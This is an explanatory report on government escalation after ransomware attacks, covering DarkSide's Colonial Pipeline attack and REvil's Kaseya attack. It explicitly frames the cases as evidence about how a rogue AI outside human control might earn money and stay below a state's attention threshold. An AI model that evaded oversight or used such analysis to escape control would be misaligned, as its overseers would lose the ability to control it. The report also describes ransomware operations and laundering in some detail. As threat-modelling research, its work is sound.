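# Government escalation after ransomware attacks on pipelines and hospitals, and what it suggests about a rogue AI

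## How ransomware gangs work and what a visibility threshold would mean

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Criminals use it against companies, schools, local councils and hospitals. Gangs named 2,122 new victims on their own websites in the first three months of 2026, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), a security company's quarterly survey. A few attacks have drawn a far stronger government response than the thousands of others. The best known is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast.

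Episodes like that one suggest a visibility threshold, a level of public harm or notoriety beyond which a state treats a gang as a national priority. If such a threshold exists and crossing it ruins a gang, it limits how large a gang can grow. This matters to people who study rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and any other human. Such a system might also need to earn money and avoid notice while it grew, so a dependable state response to conspicuous outlaws would limit its growth too.

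### From break-in to payout

An attack starts with access to the victim's network. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes the usual routes. Criminals scan the internet for devices with known flaws, guess weak passwords, or buy passwords that other malware has stolen from people's browsers. Initial access brokers specialise in this stage. They buy stolen logins in bulk, test them, check how much each company earns, and resell the promising ones. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

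Most gangs take whatever victims they can find that look able to pay, and rarely set out to hit a particular company. The NCSC and NCA point out that modern supply chains are too complex for a criminal to know which essential services depend on the company he has just attacked. These gangs therefore have limited control over how notorious they become.

Once inside, the intruder moves from machine to machine, copies sensitive data and then encrypts the files so that only someone with the decryption key can read them. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of one of the largest gangs, describes this sequence in detail. Most ransomware also deletes local backups. A company with good backups elsewhere can rebuild its systems without paying, but it can't take back its customers' stolen records. Gangs exploit this with a leak site, a website where they name victims and publish stolen data to force payment.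 Security researchers call the combination of encryption and data theft double extortion. The first public leak site appeared in 2019, and roughly 80 groups had set one up by the time Ian Gray and colleagues wrote *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti gang.

The gang sets its demand according to the victim's revenue, often with a short deadline. Many victims hire a professional negotiator, who bargains with the attackers through a chat page on the gang's site and, if the victim decides to pay, buys and sends the cryptocurrency. One negotiator had apparently paid many ransoms from the same cluster of Bitcoin addresses. In *Showing the Receipts*, Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024) followed the public ledger from that cluster to 465 likely ransom addresses, which had received $401 million. The criminals split the coins and pass them through several exchanges, some of them complicit, before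 turning them into spendable money.

Most victims now refuse to pay. According to The Record, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis found that 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low. Chainalysis tracked about $820 million in payments that year, and the median payment was $59,565.

Two parties usually share the ransom. Under ransomware as a service, an operator builds and runs the ransomware, along with the payment and leak sites. Hackers called affiliates use the ransomware to break into victims' systems and keep most of each ransom. Under LockBit's standard terms, the affiliate kept $800,000 of a $1 million ransom and the operator got $200,000. ALPHV, a rival also called BlackCat, let affiliates keep as much as 90%, according to *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026), which compared Conti, LockBit and ALPHV using more than 500 sources.

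According to the NCSC and NCA, operators used to take a cut of about 45%, until competition for affiliates drove it down. Cable and colleagues found that affiliates tend to get a higher percentage of larger ransoms. The split suggests that a person who can get into a large company is harder to replace than the people who wrote the software. Conti, by contrast, paid most of its hackers a salary plus commission and kept most of the profit at the centre.

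### Why a gang breaks easily and comes back easily

An operator keeps nearly everything its affiliates need in one place. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* (2024) describes the control panel that LockBit gave its affiliates. The panel contained the chats with victims, the tool for building new copies of the ransomware, a table of victims with their revenues, and an administrator's page listing the affiliates. Anyone who takes over a panel like that can read and interrupt the negotiations and start identifying the affiliates. This makes gangs vulnerable to disruption, meaning a government operation that seizes or sabotages a gang's servers, money or accounts, with or without arrests.

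The gang's other weak point is its reputation. Affiliates usually have to trust the operator to pay them, because the ransom goes to the operator first and they can't sue if their share never arrives. Some operators run exit scams, in which they shut down the business and keep money they owe to affiliates, often blaming the police. LockBit attracted affiliates partly by letting them collect the ransom themselves and then pass on the operator's 20%.

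Victims also have to trust the gang's name, since they don't want to pay for a key that doesn't work. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment maker, interviewed a self-described LockBit operator in 2020 and concluded that keeping promises to victims was an important part of the business. Check Point Research argues that large gangs invest in reliable decryption for the same reason, while short-lived ones often don't. For example, a bug in the ransomware of a small group named Obscura permanently ruins any file over one gigabyte, whether or not the victim pays. A seizure hurts both kinds of trust, because affiliates start to wonder who has been reading their messages and victims have less reason to think the gang can keep its promises.

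But very little of what the police seize is hard to replace. Writing ransomware isn't technically difficult. The NCSC and NCA found the source code of one strain on sale for as little as $2,000, and anyone can use the leaked code of Conti or of LockBit's third version. Affiliates keep their skills, their tools and their access to any networks they have already broken into. Many work for several gangs at a time, so losing one may cost them a few weeks' income. After a disruption, affiliates and attacks tend to move to other gangs (displacement), and the disrupted gang's members tend to return under a new name (a rebrand).

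The Gentlemen, a gang that launched in September 2025, shows how little a new operation needs. An affiliate of Qilin, the most active gang of the period, founded it after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The operators already had about 14,700 hacked firewalls, each a possible way into a company. In the first quarter of 2026 they claimed 166 victims, which Check Point Research ranked third in the world. Police action did not cause this split, but an affiliate fleeing a disruption would have the same assets.

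A study of 865 ransomware attacks in Australia, New Zealand, Britain and Canada between 2020 and 2022 found that gangs lasted an average of 1.36 years, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *New AIC research examines the evolution and activities of ransomware criminal groups*. Police action could explain such short lives, but so could gangs changing their names, so the disappearance of a brand is weak evidence by itself that the police have shut a gang down.

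### Safe havens

Many ransomware criminals work from a safe haven, a country whose government does not arrest or extradite them. *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, distinguishes governments that want to act but lack the capacity from governments that choose to tolerate the criminals. Russia is the main example of the second kind. Conti, LockBit and ALPHV all had Russian origins. Some of the best-known Russian-language groups have links with the Russian state, but the British agencies think it highly likely that in most cases the state only tolerates them.

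That tolerance has conditions. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a shift from near-total noninterference to selective arrests after an international police campaign began in May 2024. It adds that the timing of detentions and releases has tracked Russia's diplomacy. The same analysis found that several layers of protection still shielded the people behind Conti, so SecurityWeek, a trade publication, seems to overstate the change in concluding that Russia is no longer a safe haven. Protection now depends more openly on being useful to the Russian authorities and not embarrassing them, so a gang could conceivably become too visible for Moscow as well as for Washington.

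Police therefore depend heavily on suspects travelling. In May 2026 Japanese officers arrested a 28-year-old Russian at a hotel in Osaka after learning he planned a holiday there. Japan then extradited him to Germany, where prosecutors wanted him over a Qilin attack (Greig, *Japan confirms arrest of Russian Qilin operative, extradition to Germany*, 2026). In November Italy extradited a Kazakh national to face American charges over the extortion of hospitals and schools (US Department of Justice, *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy*, 2026). The United States also secured the extradition of three Russians in separate cybercrime cases between June and early September (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June*, 2026).

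Phipps and Nurse describe arrests outside Russia as increasingly frequent, while Eckel, in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* (2026), still calls the detention of Russian hackers abroad relatively unusual. They can both be right, since a few extraditions in a summer may be more than there used to be but still few compared with the 70 or so gangs with active leak sites. The risk has changed much less for criminals who stay at home, which is why governments put so much effort into targeting servers and cryptocurrency, imposing sanctions and publicly naming suspects.

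### Four claims in one

The idea of a visibility threshold combines four claims, and some of them could hold while others fail.

1. Some attacks cross a threshold of public harm.
2. Crossing it draws a concentrated response, in which several agencies or states direct unusual resources at one gang at the same time.
3. The response damages the gang.
4. The prospect of such a response holds all gangs below some size.

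Testing the first claim requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the government's response, such as how many days a service was down, how many patients or drivers went without care or fuel, or how much the damage cost. If the threshold is defined as the point at which governments react, every strong reaction confirms the claim. The claim would be supported if a few attacks drew far more official attention than the rest and officials treated them as a different sort of event, but a gradual rise in attention as harm increased would count against it.

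Evidence for the second claim depends largely on the response lag, which is the time between a triggering attack and the first government action that damages the attacker. A short lag would support the claim, especially if agencies that had previously taken no interest joined in and gave the attack as their reason. Equally harmful attacks that drew no unusual response would count against it. The lag is harder to interpret if investigators were already inside the gang when the notorious attack happened, because the operation might have gone ahead anyway. Policy can also shift for independent reasons. In 2021 the Ransomware Task Force, convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, recommended that the United States designate ransomware a national security threat, which would raise the effort against all gangs without any single attack setting it off. James Babbage, head of threats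 at Britain's National Crime Agency, wrote in the 2023 white paper that investigating one attack "will rarely be productive in itself", and that his agency prefers to go after the services that many gangs share.

Judging whether a response damaged a gang depends more on tracking its people than its name. The third claim gains support if affiliates leave, income falls, and neither recovers under the old name or a new one for about a year. It loses support if the same people are back at the same volume within months. An operator's own announcement that the police have finished off the gang is weak evidence, because an operator running an exit scam might say the same thing. The usual measures are also flawed. Leak sites omit victims who paid quickly and may include recycled or invented ones, while estimates of total payments rise as analysts trace more transactions (Chainalysis first put 2024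 at $813 million and later at $892 million). A response could also ruin the targeted gang while the public faces about as many attacks as before. Check Point Research describes a recurring pattern in which affiliates scatter after a police operation and the surviving gangs absorb them and grow.

The fourth claim is the most important for the idea of a cap and the hardest to test, because it concerns attacks that never happen. The best evidence for it would be restraint by the gangs. Many operators do forbid affiliates to attack hospitals or critical infrastructure, and the NCSC and NCA interpret the enforcement of these rules as a way of managing police attention, though enforcement varies and often comes only after the break-in. Only 13.3% of The Gentlemen's victims were in the United States, against 49.6% for all gangs. Check Point Research thinks this is probably because the gang attacked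 wherever its hacked firewalls were, though it considers fear of American law enforcement a possible reason. Other gangs show no sign of such caution. Play, one of the more active, had 85% of its victims in the United States, and 13% of Anubis's victims were in healthcare, well above the average.

The evidence on gang size is mixed. The ten largest gangs accounted for 71% of named victims in early 2026, up from 57% in the third quarter of 2025, and Qilin had led the table for three quarters running. According to the Australian institute's summary, larger and more active groups tend to last longer, which is the opposite of what a cap on growth would predict, although groups that last longer also have more time to grow. A gang can also become large without becoming notorious if it robs hundreds of mid-sized manufacturers and the attacks don't make the news, and a cap on notoriety wouldn't limit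 that kind of growth. The strongest evidence against the fourth claim would be a gang that did grave public harm, stayed near the top of the table for years afterwards, and faced no harsher response than it had when it was small.

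## The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 and the retreat of DarkSide

Colonial Pipeline runs about 5,500 miles of pipe between Texas and New Jersey and carries some 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 one of its employees found a ransom note on the company's system. It came from DarkSide, a ransomware-as-a-service gang that had surfaced on Russian-language forums the previous August. Within a week the US president had publicly threatened the gang, and it had announced that it was closing. US officials denied shutting it down, although the usual account, in which the United States crushed DarkSide for provoking it, is partly right.

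### Six days without the pipeline

The hackers had broken in on 29 April through a remote-access account, Courthouse News reported. Colonial had not meant the account to be in use, and it needed only a password. The hackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then encrypted the company's business computers.

Colonial itself shut down the pipeline, for the first time in the company's history. As far as investigators could tell, the attackers hadn't touched it. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate hearing a month later that even a one percent chance that the attackers had reached the control systems was reason enough to shut it down (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, noted that several publications gave a different reason, that the billing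 system was down and Colonial had no way to get paid. On either account, the attackers didn't choose to cut off the fuel, though they might have foreseen the risk from the company's name.

Drivers began panic buying. Nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, according to a figure Senator Josh Hawley cited at the hearing. Several south-eastern governors declared states of emergency, and the federal government convened nine departments and agencies. According to the White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (2021), by 11 May these agencies had relaxed fuel standards, let tanker drivers serving 18 states and the District of Columbia work longer hours, and started looking for trains and ships that could carry fuel.

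Nearly all of that effort went into moving fuel, and very little of it could hurt DarkSide, but it shows how much the shortage worried Washington. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that senior officials were "acutely sensitive" to pictures of queues at filling stations just before the summer driving season, and Republicans were already comparing Joe Biden to Jimmy Carter.

Colonial called the FBI within hours, and the FBI brought in a California team that already specialised in DarkSide. On 8 May a group of private companies, working with the White House, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, switched off American servers where the hackers kept stolen files before sending them to Russia. *Cyber sleuths blunted the pipeline hack* (Robertson and Turton, 2021) reported that the shutdown recovered Colonial's data and disrupted attacks on more than two dozen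 other victims.

The response lag was therefore only about one day. But the FBI had been investigating DarkSide for over a year, according to KTVZ's *US recovers millions in cryptocurrency paid to Colonial Pipeline ransomware hackers*, so it had laid the groundwork before the attack. On 8 May the pipeline had been shut for a day and the worst of the queues were still to come, so the agencies more likely moved quickly because of the pipeline's importance than because of public anger about fuel.

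On the evening of 7 May, Blount decided to negotiate. The next day Colonial paid about 75 bitcoin, then worth roughly $4.4 million. The decryption key worked, though not perfectly. Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of 12 May, but a month later it was still restoring seven finance systems.

DarkSide seems to have been alarmed by its affiliate's attack. On 10 May it issued a statement calling itself apolitical. "Our goal is to make money and not creating problems for society," it said, and it promised to check each company that its affiliates wanted to encrypt. RAND's *Is DarkSide Really Sorry?* (2021) remarked that this might sound like satire. The next day the gang still took a ransom of about $4.4 million from Brenntag, a chemical distributor, according to Zero Day's *Darkside Retreats to the Dark*.

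On 13 May, Biden said that the attackers were probably living in Russia, that he didn't believe the Russian government was involved, and that his officials were in direct contact with Moscow. He also said the United States would "pursue a measure to disrupt their ability to operate". When a reporter asked whether he was ruling out retaliatory cyberattacks, he answered "No" (The White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident*, 2021). Later that day DarkSide's website went offline.

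### Following the coins

On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had seized most of the ransom Colonial had paid. An FBI agent's affidavit, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021), describes how the bureau found the money.

Bitcoin keeps a public ledger of every transaction. The ledger records coins moving between addresses, which work somewhat like account numbers, but it doesn't name their owners. To spend the coins at an address a person needs its private key, a secret that works like a password. Anybody can therefore follow a ransom, but only someone with the right key can take it. Colonial gave the FBI the address it had been told to pay, and the agent followed the coins from there:

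1. On 8 May the ransom address received two payments totalling 75.0005 bitcoin.
2. Later that day the coins passed through other addresses and then split. About 63.75 went to one address and 11.25 to another.
3. On 9 May, 63.7 of the 63.75 moved to a new address. A public ledger-searching tool grouped this address with at least 23 others in one wallet, meaning that one holder probably controlled them all.
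4. On 27 May that wallet sent 69.6 bitcoin, including Colonial's 63.7, to a single address, where they stayed.
5. On 7 June a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, authorised the seizure of the 63.7 coins. The affidavit states that the FBI in Northern California had the private key to the last address.

Only the final step in this sequence required special access. The affidavit doesn't explain how the FBI got the key or identify who moved the coins on 27 May. If the FBI moved them, it controlled the hacker's wallet at least eleven days before the announcement. If the hacker did, he sent them to an address whose key the FBI already had or could get.

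In Vice's *How Did the Feds Seize the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Bitcoins*, Nick Neuman, who ran the Bitcoin security company Casa, offered three possible explanations. The hacker could have left the coins with an exchange or custodian that had servers in California, which Neuman thought would be a beginner's mistake. The hacker could have kept the key on a rented server in the United States, and the FBI could have compelled the hosting company to hand over the server. Or agents could have found the hacker in California and taken the device that held the key, which Neuman considered the least likely. He dismissed the idea that the FBI had broken Bitcoin's encryption.

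The court papers place the key in Northern California, but it may have been there only because the FBI's DarkSide specialists worked in San Francisco. Its location may therefore be weaker evidence of a company or server in the region than it seems. An FBI official would not confirm the method, and said that the bureau could get access to a wallet wherever it was.

The FBI recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin Colonial had paid, or 85%, but the recovered coins were worth only about 52% of the ransom's original dollar value. Colonial had paid about $4.4 million, or roughly $58,700 per coin. By 7 June the price had fallen by 38% in a month, to about $36,100, so the recovered coins were worth $2.3 million. At the May price they would have been worth about $3.7 million.

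The seized money was almost certainly the affiliate's share of the ransom rather than the operator's cut. The ledger shows an almost exact 85 to 15 split on 8 May, which closely fits that arrangement. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reached this conclusion in *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate's Share of the DarkSide Ransom*, a post carried by Paladin Capital Group. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, independently told Krebs on Security the same thing. Officials spoke only of "DarkSide actors".

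The FBI had therefore taken one hacker's earnings from one attack, and DarkSide's operators kept their 11.25 coins. Elliptic counted 47 victims who had paid the gang about $90 million altogether, and the $2.3 million seized was under 3% of that. Losing this money did not ruin DarkSide, though another part of the official response may have.

### Who closed DarkSide?

DarkSide attributed its retreat to police action. An operator called Darksupp wrote that the gang had lost access to its leak site, its payment server and the servers that delivered its files. According to the message, the hosting company had blocked the control panels and would say only that it was acting at the request of law enforcement. A few hours later, the message said, somebody had emptied the payment server of money belonging to the operators and affiliates. The Record's *Darkside ransomware gang says it lost control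 of its servers & money* (2021) published the message but warned that it might be cover for an exit scam. Part of the message reached the public through a spokesman for REvil, another gang with close ties to DarkSide, so his involvement does not make it more credible.

In its farewell, DarkSide also promised to pay affiliates by 23 May and to release decryption tools for victims who hadn't yet paid. Affiliates could then keep negotiating with those victims on their own.

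The US government was suspected of disrupting DarkSide's network, but four US officials said that neither the military's Cyber Command nor any other American agency had done so, according to Nakashima (2021), in *US government denies disrupting Russian ransomware ring that hacked Colonial Pipeline*. They spoke anonymously, and the agencies' official spokespeople declined to comment, so this was not a formal denial. Still, the administration had strong reason to take credit, because it had just promised to disrupt the gang and was under pressure to look effective.

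Michael Daniel, the White House cyber coordinator under Barack Obama, thought a week was too short for an American operation. Planners would have had to find the servers, work out who owned them and which country they were in, and get approval. He made an exception for a gang the government had already prioritized. The FBI's year-long investigation may put DarkSide in that category.

The exception weakens Daniel's argument but doesn't refute it, and the money is stronger evidence than the timing. On 13 May, the day of the supposed seizure, 107.8 bitcoin, then worth $5.3 million, left the operators' wallet for a new address. The coins included the operators' cut of the Colonial ransom and sat untouched for five months. On 21 October, according to Elliptic's *DarkSide bitcoins on the move following government cyberattack against REvil ransomware group* (2021), the holder began passing them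 through a chain of new wallets, splitting off a small amount at each step, and some of the coins ended up at exchanges.

Omri Segev Moyal, who ran the security company Profero, pointed out in The Record's *DarkSide ransomware gang moves some of its Bitcoin* that a police agency would normally move seized coins to its own wallet and leave them there. These coins were instead split into small amounts, as money launderers do. The timing also suggests a nervous criminal, because the coins moved within hours of a Reuters report that several governments had hijacked REvil's servers. Moyal believed that DarkSide's operators had held the money all along.

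The affiliates' complaints fit that reading. At least four of them wrote on a hacker forum that DarkSide owed them amounts ranging from $150,000 to more than $1 million. Dmitry Smilyanets, an analyst at Recorded Future who followed the forum, told Nakashima he didn't believe the operators were incompetent enough to lose control of their payment wallet.

When the Justice Department announced its seizure in June, Krebs on Security took it as support for DarkSide's claim that the closure was involuntary. But the seized coins came from an affiliate's wallet and didn't reach the address the FBI controlled until 27 May, two weeks after DarkSide said it had lost everything, so they can't be the money that vanished on 13 May. The seizure does prove that the FBI could sometimes get hold of a DarkSide key, which makes a government seizure of the operators' wallet more plausible than it had seemed,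 but the laundering in October makes it much less plausible.

American companies had switched off some of the hackers' machines on 8 May, and a foreign police force could have asked a hosting company to block others on 13 May without the four American officials counting it as a US operation. The operators could then have used the loss of servers as an excuse to keep their affiliates' money, though another criminal might have stolen the coins instead. The most likely explanation is an exit scam, possibly prompted by a limited police action. US officials publicly confirmed seizing the 63.7 bitcoin, but never confirmed taking down DarkSide's servers or emptying its operators' wallet.

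Fear of the United States could still have led DarkSide to shut down. An operator who expects the FBI or Cyber Command to come after him has a good reason to take the money and leave early. This explanation would support the idea of a visibility threshold, but it would mean that the gang quit because of what it expected the state to do, before the state had done much damage.

### How other criminals reacted

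Other criminals quickly distanced themselves. On 13 May the administrator of XSS, a popular Russian-language crime forum, banned discussion of ransomware moneymaking programmes. "There's too much publicity," he wrote, in Krebs on Security's translation, complaining that people now associated the word ransomware with geopolitical tensions and government-backed hacking. Other forums began to impose similar bans. Ransomware operators advertised for affiliates on these forums, so the bans made recruiting harder.

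REvil, which The Record described as arguably the largest ransomware operation at the time, responded that it would stop advertising and work only with a small group of trusted affiliates. It also banned attacks on healthcare, education and any country's government, and required affiliates to get approval before infecting a victim. REvil said it would drop any affiliate that broke the rules and give the victim a free decryption key. A smaller gang, Avaddon, announced similar rules within hours.

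These announcements are some of the best evidence that criminals respond to the prospect of a crackdown. The XSS administrator gave publicity as his reason, and nobody had seized his forum. The announcements also came too close together to be a coincidence. Intel 471, a company that monitors such forums, tied all of the announcements to the reaction to that week's attacks.

But the new rules were less restrictive than they seemed. DarkSide had already forbidden attacks on healthcare, funeral services, education, the public sector and charities, but that list didn't cover a privately owned pipeline. REvil's list of forbidden targets had the same gap. At the end of May, ransomware shut down the meat processor JBS, including nine beef plants in the United States, and the FBI attributed the attack to REvil. Requiring approval for every victim protects essential companies only if the operator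 can judge which companies the public can't do without.

Intel 471 expected many operators to withdraw into closed groups and return under new names with altered ransomware. It thought they were trying to avoid attention rather than giving up crime. It also reported that BitMix, which DarkSide, REvil and Avaddon had used to launder their bitcoin, had apparently stopped working. Extortion continued to spread regardless, according to TRT World's *Servers of US oil pipeline hackers Darkside gets shut down* (2021).

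### A higher priority in Washington

The Justice Department's Ransomware and Digital Extortion Task Force coordinated the June seizure. According to the department's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*, the task force's job was to track and dismantle ransomware, identify and prosecute the people responsible, and go after the services the trade depends on. It is separate from the Institute for Security and Technology's Ransomware Task Force.

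The Justice Department set up its ransomware task force in April 2021, a few weeks before the Colonial attack, although Biden called it new when he mentioned it on 13 May. Seizing most of the ransom Colonial had paid was the task force's first operation of this kind, according to WSVN's *US recovers most of ransom paid after Colonial Pipeline hack*. Some increase in effort against ransomware would therefore have happened without the attack.

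Other changes followed more directly from the attack. On 3 June Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, sent every federal prosecutor new guidelines that centralised reporting on ransomware cases. Before that, an office investigating one affiliate might not have known that another office was investigating the same gang. The Institute for Security and Technology's task force had recommended something similar that spring, before the attack made it urgent. In late May the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks to CISA. It had relied on voluntary cooperation until then.

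The military's role also grew. General Paul Nakasone, who led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, said the government had previously treated ransomware as a job for law enforcement. In an interview reported in The Hill's *US military hacking unit targets cyber criminals behind ransomware attacks*, he explained that attacks such as Colonial had changed that by hitting critical infrastructure. In December 2021 he confirmed that Cyber Command had acted against ransomware groups but would not discuss particular operations.

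The government's response to the Colonial Pipeline attack wasn't a complete break with the past. Riley notes in *Cyber Command boss acknowledges US military actions against ransomware groups* that Cyber Command had reportedly tried to disable TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver malware, before the 2020 election. Riley also describes the administration's campaign as a reaction to a series of attacks, including the July attack on the software company Kaseya, and not just to Colonial. Talks with Russia and the pursuit of REvil belong to that later stage.

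The Colonial attack is therefore good evidence that a sufficiently disruptive attack draws a concentrated government response. Several agencies acted against the gang within a day, the president threatened it within a week, and prosecutors and the military changed how they worked within months. It is weaker evidence that one attack can create such a response from nothing, since the FBI team, the task force and the policy advice were all in place before the attack.

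### The return as BlackMatter

DarkSide's retreat lasted about two months. In July 2021 the gang relaunched with new servers under the name BlackMatter, according to The Record. The day after DarkSide shut down, Robert Lee, who ran the industrial security company Dragos, had said the move was almost certainly a rebranding attempt.

BlackMatter had learned from the Colonial attack, and its site told affiliates not to attack pipelines or oil refineries, along with hospitals, power stations and water treatment plants. We would expect this kind of restraint if there were a visibility threshold, but it was narrow. By 18 October BlackMatter had drawn enough attention for US agencies to publish a security advisory warning of its attacks on critical infrastructure, including two American food and agriculture organisations.

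The gang was also losing money without knowing why. Emsisoft, a security company, had found a flaw in BlackMatter's ransomware that allowed it to unlock victims' files without the gang's decryption key. Emsisoft kept the flaw secret so that the operators wouldn't fix it, and reached victims through police and other contacts. It revealed the work in October, after the gang had fixed the flaw. For an affiliate, a flaw like this is worse than a police raid on somebody else, because he breaks in and the victim then recovers without paying him.

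At the start of November, BlackMatter told its affiliates that it was closing because of pressure from the authorities and that part of its team was no longer available. The message resembled DarkSide's farewell in May and deserves similar caution, since no government announced an operation that had shut BlackMatter down. But it is more believable than DarkSide's, because the gang had just been the subject of a federal advisory, had seen governments hijack REvil's servers, and had been having problems with its own software.

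When BlackMatter closed, its affiliates moved victims who were still negotiating to LockBit's site, where they could go on demanding payment under another gang's name. The closure therefore changed very little for those victims.

DarkSide had lasted about nine months and BlackMatter about four, both well short of the 16-month average that the Australian study found. The gang lost two names to notoriety in six months, but the people behind them suffered much less damage. They lost some servers, one affiliate's share of one ransom, the trust of the affiliates they hadn't paid, and a couple of months' business. ALPHV appeared that same November, and the FBI later linked many of its developers and money launderers to DarkSide and BlackMatter.

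## The Kaseya attack of 2021 and the pursuit of REvil

On 2 July 2021, at the start of the Independence Day weekend, a hacker using REvil's ransomware attacked Kaseya, a Florida company that makes software for managing other companies' computers. The attack reached up to 1,500 businesses at once. Seven weeks earlier, DarkSide had closed and REvil had promised to approve its affiliates' targets in advance. The FBI, the US military and an allied intelligence service pursued the gang, which shut down in July, came back in September and shut down again in October. Only the October shutdown was clearly the work of governments. The FBI withheld the victims' decryption key during the summer while it planned a takedown that never happened.

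REvil was experienced by then. It appeared in spring 2019, just as an older gang, GandCrab, was announcing its retirement. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that many researchers concluded GandCrab had reorganised under a new name. REvil's spokesman, who called himself Unknown or UNKN, put $1 million into a crime forum's escrow account to prove that the gang was serious. REvil mostly targeted companies with revenues above $100 million and insurance likely to cover a ransom.

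### One supplier, up to 1,500 businesses

Many small businesses have no IT staff and hire a managed service provider, a contractor that looks after many clients' computers. Kaseya sold these contractors a tool for installing software on all their clients' machines from one place. The clients' machines accepted whatever came through the tool, since their legitimate updates arrived the same way.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya*, the hacker spread malicious code through a Kaseya product, whose own functions then delivered REvil's ransomware to machines on the customers' networks. The ransomware encrypted the files on those machines, without the hacker having to break into the small businesses one at a time.

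The attack directly hit only 54 of Kaseya's customers, most of them managed service providers, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Through them it reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses. REvil demanded between $45,000 and $5 million from individual victims, depending on their size. It also offered to sell Kaseya a key that would unlock every victim's files for $70 million.

Few of the businesses hit through Kaseya would have drawn national attention alone, as Colonial did because it carried so much fuel. The attack was conspicuous because hundreds of small companies lost their computers on the same weekend. Many small harms together can apparently draw national attention, so attacking through a supplier makes a gang both richer and harder to ignore. American efforts to stop REvil accelerated after the attack, according to *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline*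 (2021), a Reuters report carried by Arab News.

### The key the FBI held

Sometime in 2021, an allied intelligence agency secretly broke into REvil's servers. Alperovitch and Ward (2021) give the fullest account of what followed in *REvil Is Down*. They don't name the country, but they think it was probably collecting intelligence. The agency obtained the universal decryption key for Kaseya's victims and the private keys that controlled the gang's websites.

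It isn't clear whether the break-in came before or after the Kaseya attack. According to Krebs on Security, the FBI later announced that it had been inside the servers before 2 July. Alperovitch and Ward date the hack to "earlier this year" in one passage and to July in another. If the earlier date is right, the pursuit of REvil didn't begin as a reaction to Kaseya, and access to the gang's servers didn't prevent its most notorious attack. The pursuit could still have been a reaction to the attack on the meat processor JBS at the end of May.

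The FBI had the universal key very soon after the attack, according to CPO Magazine. It gave the key to Kaseya on 21 July, 19 days after the attack. Kaseya told the public only that a "trusted source" had supplied it. The Washington Post revealed the delay in September, and CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks* summarised the findings.

Officials gave the Post two main reasons for holding back the key. The FBI was planning an operation to disrupt REvil and didn't want to alert the gang, and a government assessment had found that the harm was less severe than officials first feared. An extract in Slashdot's *FBI Held Back Ransomware Decryption Key From Businesses* adds that other agencies had agreed to the delay. An FBI official also cited the need to test a decryption tool thoroughly before victims run it.

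The planned operation never took place, because REvil's websites went offline on 13 July. The FBI then kept the key for another eight days, even though there was no longer an active gang to alert. Testing might explain the delay. The FBI may also have wanted to protect its access in case the gang came back, which it did.

### Why REvil vanished in July

REvil's websites disappeared four days after Joe Biden urged Vladimir Putin to act against ransomware groups in Russia (Morris, Fortune, 2021). Unknown had also gone silent. The timing led some people to suspect that the Russian authorities had told the gang to lie low, according to Computer Weekly's *Multi-government operation targets REvil ransomware group* (2021).

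REvil later gave a different explanation in an October post, which Alperovitch and Ward summarise. The gang said that Unknown had vanished without warning, and that the others took the sites down while they tried to find out whether the police had caught him. They eventually presumed he was dead. Reuters, however, reported that Unknown disappeared after the sites went down. If he vanished first, his absence probably frightened the gang into closing, but if he left afterwards, he may just have been following a plan.

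American officials told the Post that the July shutdown happened without US intervention. They had little reason to lie, since this meant admitting that their target had escaped before they were ready. Moscow may have pressured REvil to close, which would make the shutdown an indirect result of Biden's call. But there's no direct evidence for this beyond the four-day gap between the call and the shutdown, and a gang under firm orders from the Kremlin probably wouldn't have reopened two months later. Fear of the police is a simpler explanation, and it fits what REvil said about itself. Like DarkSide, REvil seems to have shut down because of what it expected governments to do.

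### The October operation

REvil came back in September under a leader who called himself 0_neday. By then victims everywhere were using the universal key. On 9 September the gang said one of its coders had misclicked and sent out the key by accident. It seems not to have suspected a break-in. The gang soon claimed at least eight new victims, including a plastics manufacturer and a legal aid service for the poor.

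When 0_neday and his colleagues restored the gang's websites from backups, they unknowingly restarted systems that the police already controlled, which gave the police access again. Oleg Skulkin of the security company Group-IB told Reuters that somebody had turned the gang's own favourite tactic, tampering with backups, against it. If REvil had rebuilt its servers from scratch, the governments might have lost access.

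The FBI shared what it had with Cyber Command. REvil's leak site, which it called the Happy Blog, ran on Tor, a network that hides where websites are hosted. A Tor site's address depends on a private key, so anyone with a copy of the key can put up a second site at the same address. Cyber Command used the stolen keys to do this, which stopped visitors from reaching the real site. The security company Flashpoint, cited by The CyberWire, identified the keys as belonging to Unknown.

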